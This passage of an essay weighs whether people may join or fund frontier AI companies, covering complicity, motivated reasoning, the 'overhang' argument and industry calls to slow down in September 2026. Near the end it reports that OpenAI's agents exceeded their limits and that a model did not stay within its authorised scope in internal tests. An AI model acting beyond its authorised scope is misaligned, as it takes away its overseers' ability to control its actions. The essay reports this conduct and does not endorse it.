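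The author recommends that people choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group than themselves. This resembles the first rule that Alexander tried, and the example of Ukraine is a problem for it too. The advice is more plausible for people who really do belong to a large group of similar people. An engineer who thinks "my joining makes little difference" knows that hundreds of others are thinking the same, whereas Ukraine has no influence over the invader's generals.

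A safety researcher also can't be sure that her work stays separate from the race. One method trains models on people's ratings of their answers. According to *What just happened?*, researchers at all three leading companies presented this method as work on alignment. It also helped turn language models into popular products. DeepMind's chief executive said nobody could have built a real chatbot without it. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, doubts that it was very important for ChatGPT. If he is wrong, researchers who joined only to make AI safer helped bring billions of dollars into the industry. An investor has even less control, because the company can spend her money on anything.

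Even if joining reduces the overall risk, critics may still call it complicity, meaning a share in a wrong that others mainly commit. In another forum discussion, one critic argued that if several people are plotting to murder Bob, it is still wrong to try to murder him yourself by a method slightly less likely to work. A defender of plans like Anthropic's instead compared them to a surgeon performing a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The critic replied that a surgeon needs the patient's consent.

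Neither comparison fits well. The plotters want Bob dead, while nobody at Anthropic is trying to cause extinction. Doctors operate without consent in an emergency if the patient is unconscious and will probably die otherwise, but members of the public are conscious, and most have never had the chance to consent or refuse. A contractualist who judges beforehand could still permit the job if it lowers each person's own risk of death, but the priest could not, because he thinks that people may refuse even a gamble that favours them.

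### Disgust and convenience

Each side also calls the other biased. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that some of the least sensible people worried about AI once attracted the most attention. He says they used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

A better example for his purpose appeared in September 2026, after the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at over 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Newport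 writes that the staff then declared they had no interest in stopping, but neither Hubinger nor the other employee Newport quotes says this. Newport also claims that the companies could abandon their most dangerous systems at almost no cost to their projected revenue, but he gives no figures.

Moral coherence would produce claims like these, but Newport might have formed his opinion about revenue before he got angry, and readers can't tell from an essay which came first.

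Critics accuse insiders of letting convenient calculations override a sound rule. *What just happened?* describes the "overhang" argument that if people delay one part of AI development while other parts advance, progress will later come in a dangerous jump, so it is safer to speed up the delayed part now. It says safety researchers applied this argument to one part after another, until they had tried to accelerate almost everything. It also recalls Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, arguing that faster progress in algorithms would prevent an overhang of computing power, and recounts the later discovery that he was planning to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would produce more computing power.

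That does look suspicious, and the author admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of his own reason for joining OpenAI. Some of the arguments could still have been right, and he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He also accused Amodei of refusing to hold back an influential paper, then withdrew the claim after seeing more evidence. Critics of self-serving reasoning can believe convenient things too, though he deserves credit for correcting this one in public.

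The experimental evidence for the first charge is better than for the second. Liu and Ditto's moral essays changed factual beliefs, but money didn't change beliefs in Barron and colleagues' experiment. Barron's participants were only deciding about a donation, though, whereas an employee may have to give up a career, a fortune in shares and the good opinion of most of her friends. One commenter on *What just happened?* thought that hardly anyone consciously agrees to endanger the world for money. In the commenter's view, people's beliefs change until the well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful, and clever people are only better at justifying it.

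Both charges could be true, and neither would show whether the companies are dangerous. A critic can test her own reasoning by asking whether she would still object if the risk were 1 in a million. If she would, she should stop giving the risk estimate as her reason. An insider can write down in advance what would make him leave, and *What just happened?* recommends that people do this in public. Carlsmith says he will have a strong reason to leave if he can no longer write as freely as he wants, but he names no comparably definite sign that the danger has become too great.

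### What agreed probabilities would settle

Suppose everybody in the dispute accepted the same estimates of the danger and of how each choice would change it.

| Disagreement | Would the shared estimates settle it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a careful company lowers the total risk | Yes |
| Whether a pause would make things worse | Mostly |
| Whether a sceptical engineer may stay in her job | Partly, since she could no longer say that she doubts the danger |
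| Whether anyone may endanger people without their consent in order to protect them | No |
| How much the loss of future generations matters | No |
| Whether the staff are bad people | No |

The estimates would have to cover more than the chance of extinction. Soares complains that people who put that chance at 25% and people who put it at 90% waste time arguing, when both should say that the race is reckless. One commenter answered that, if the chance is 25%, many ways of stopping could leave the world worse off. He gave the example of Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would follow. He and Soares might agree if they expected a pause to have the same consequences.

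Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree about the danger, but only Coxon resigned. They may disagree about a fact, such as whether a researcher does more good inside the company. A commenter quoted in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* thought Coxon's public departure had probably done more than telling his colleagues the same thing. Another pointed out that he had arranged the newspaper coverage beforehand, so an engineer who resigned without doing so could expect much less attention. If Coxon and Hubinger agreed on these points too, any remaining disagreement would be about whether working at the company makes a researcher complicit.

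Newport differs from both because he doubts that the current kind of AI system can become superintelligent but still condemns the companies. He objects to the smaller disasters he expects them to cause, and to their taking what they themselves believe is a risk of extinction. Both complaints would stand even if extinction were proved impossible. The second would stand for the same reason that an archer who shoots at what he believes is a child has done something dreadful, even if the target turns out to be a scarecrow.

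The disagreement about future generations affects how long people would be willing to wait. Slightly under 1% of the people alive today die each year. Someone who cares only about them, and expects AI to cure ageing, might therefore refuse to delay it unless each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about 1 percentage point. A commenter under Soares's post replied that a society that kept accepting a 1% yearly risk would probably destroy itself within a century. The chance is

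1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Another commenter answered that people could take the gamble once, for AI, and then stop. The two could accept the same estimates for AI and still want very different delays, because only one of their positions counts the people who would have lived later.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

Alexander's verdict depends on his claim that no norm of restraint is working. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei published on 12 September 2026, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first proposal. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match the commitment.

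By 25 September, OpenAI had paused training its latest models after incidents in which its agents exceeded their limits, according to the Associated Press. Reuters reported three days later that the company had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. On 29 September, six technology companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, though NDTV Profit noted that nobody can legally enforce it.

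Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Google announced a new frontier model at the end of the month, with restricted access at first. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, although ETV Bharat reported that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

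These events suggest that a norm of letting outsiders inspect the work may be forming, but there is much less evidence of a norm of slowing down. OpenAI stopped because its own systems had misbehaved, which gives a company good reason to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Better evidence of a norm of slowing down would be a company that held back a model it believed it could safely sell, or one that lost staff and customers because it refused to hold back.

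Even a weak norm could change what Alexander's argument permits. He excused supporters of the most responsible company partly because nobody else was holding back. If OpenAI's pause lasts and others join it, a company that speeds up to overtake them will be exploiting their restraint, and its employees will find it harder to say that the norm had already failed. The norm would not rule out supporting AI companies in general, since every company that signed the accord intends to keep building.

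The calls also challenge Carlsmith's justification. If Amodei and Altman would both slow down provided the other did, neither can keep citing the other as the reason to race. They would have to point to Meta, Chinese companies or some future competitor, and show that this rival is close enough behind to matter. Alexander's warning about people who are eager to declare a norm dead applies here too. A company that wants to resume can always find a rival that has released something, so the companies would need to agree beforehand on what counts as breaking the pledge.
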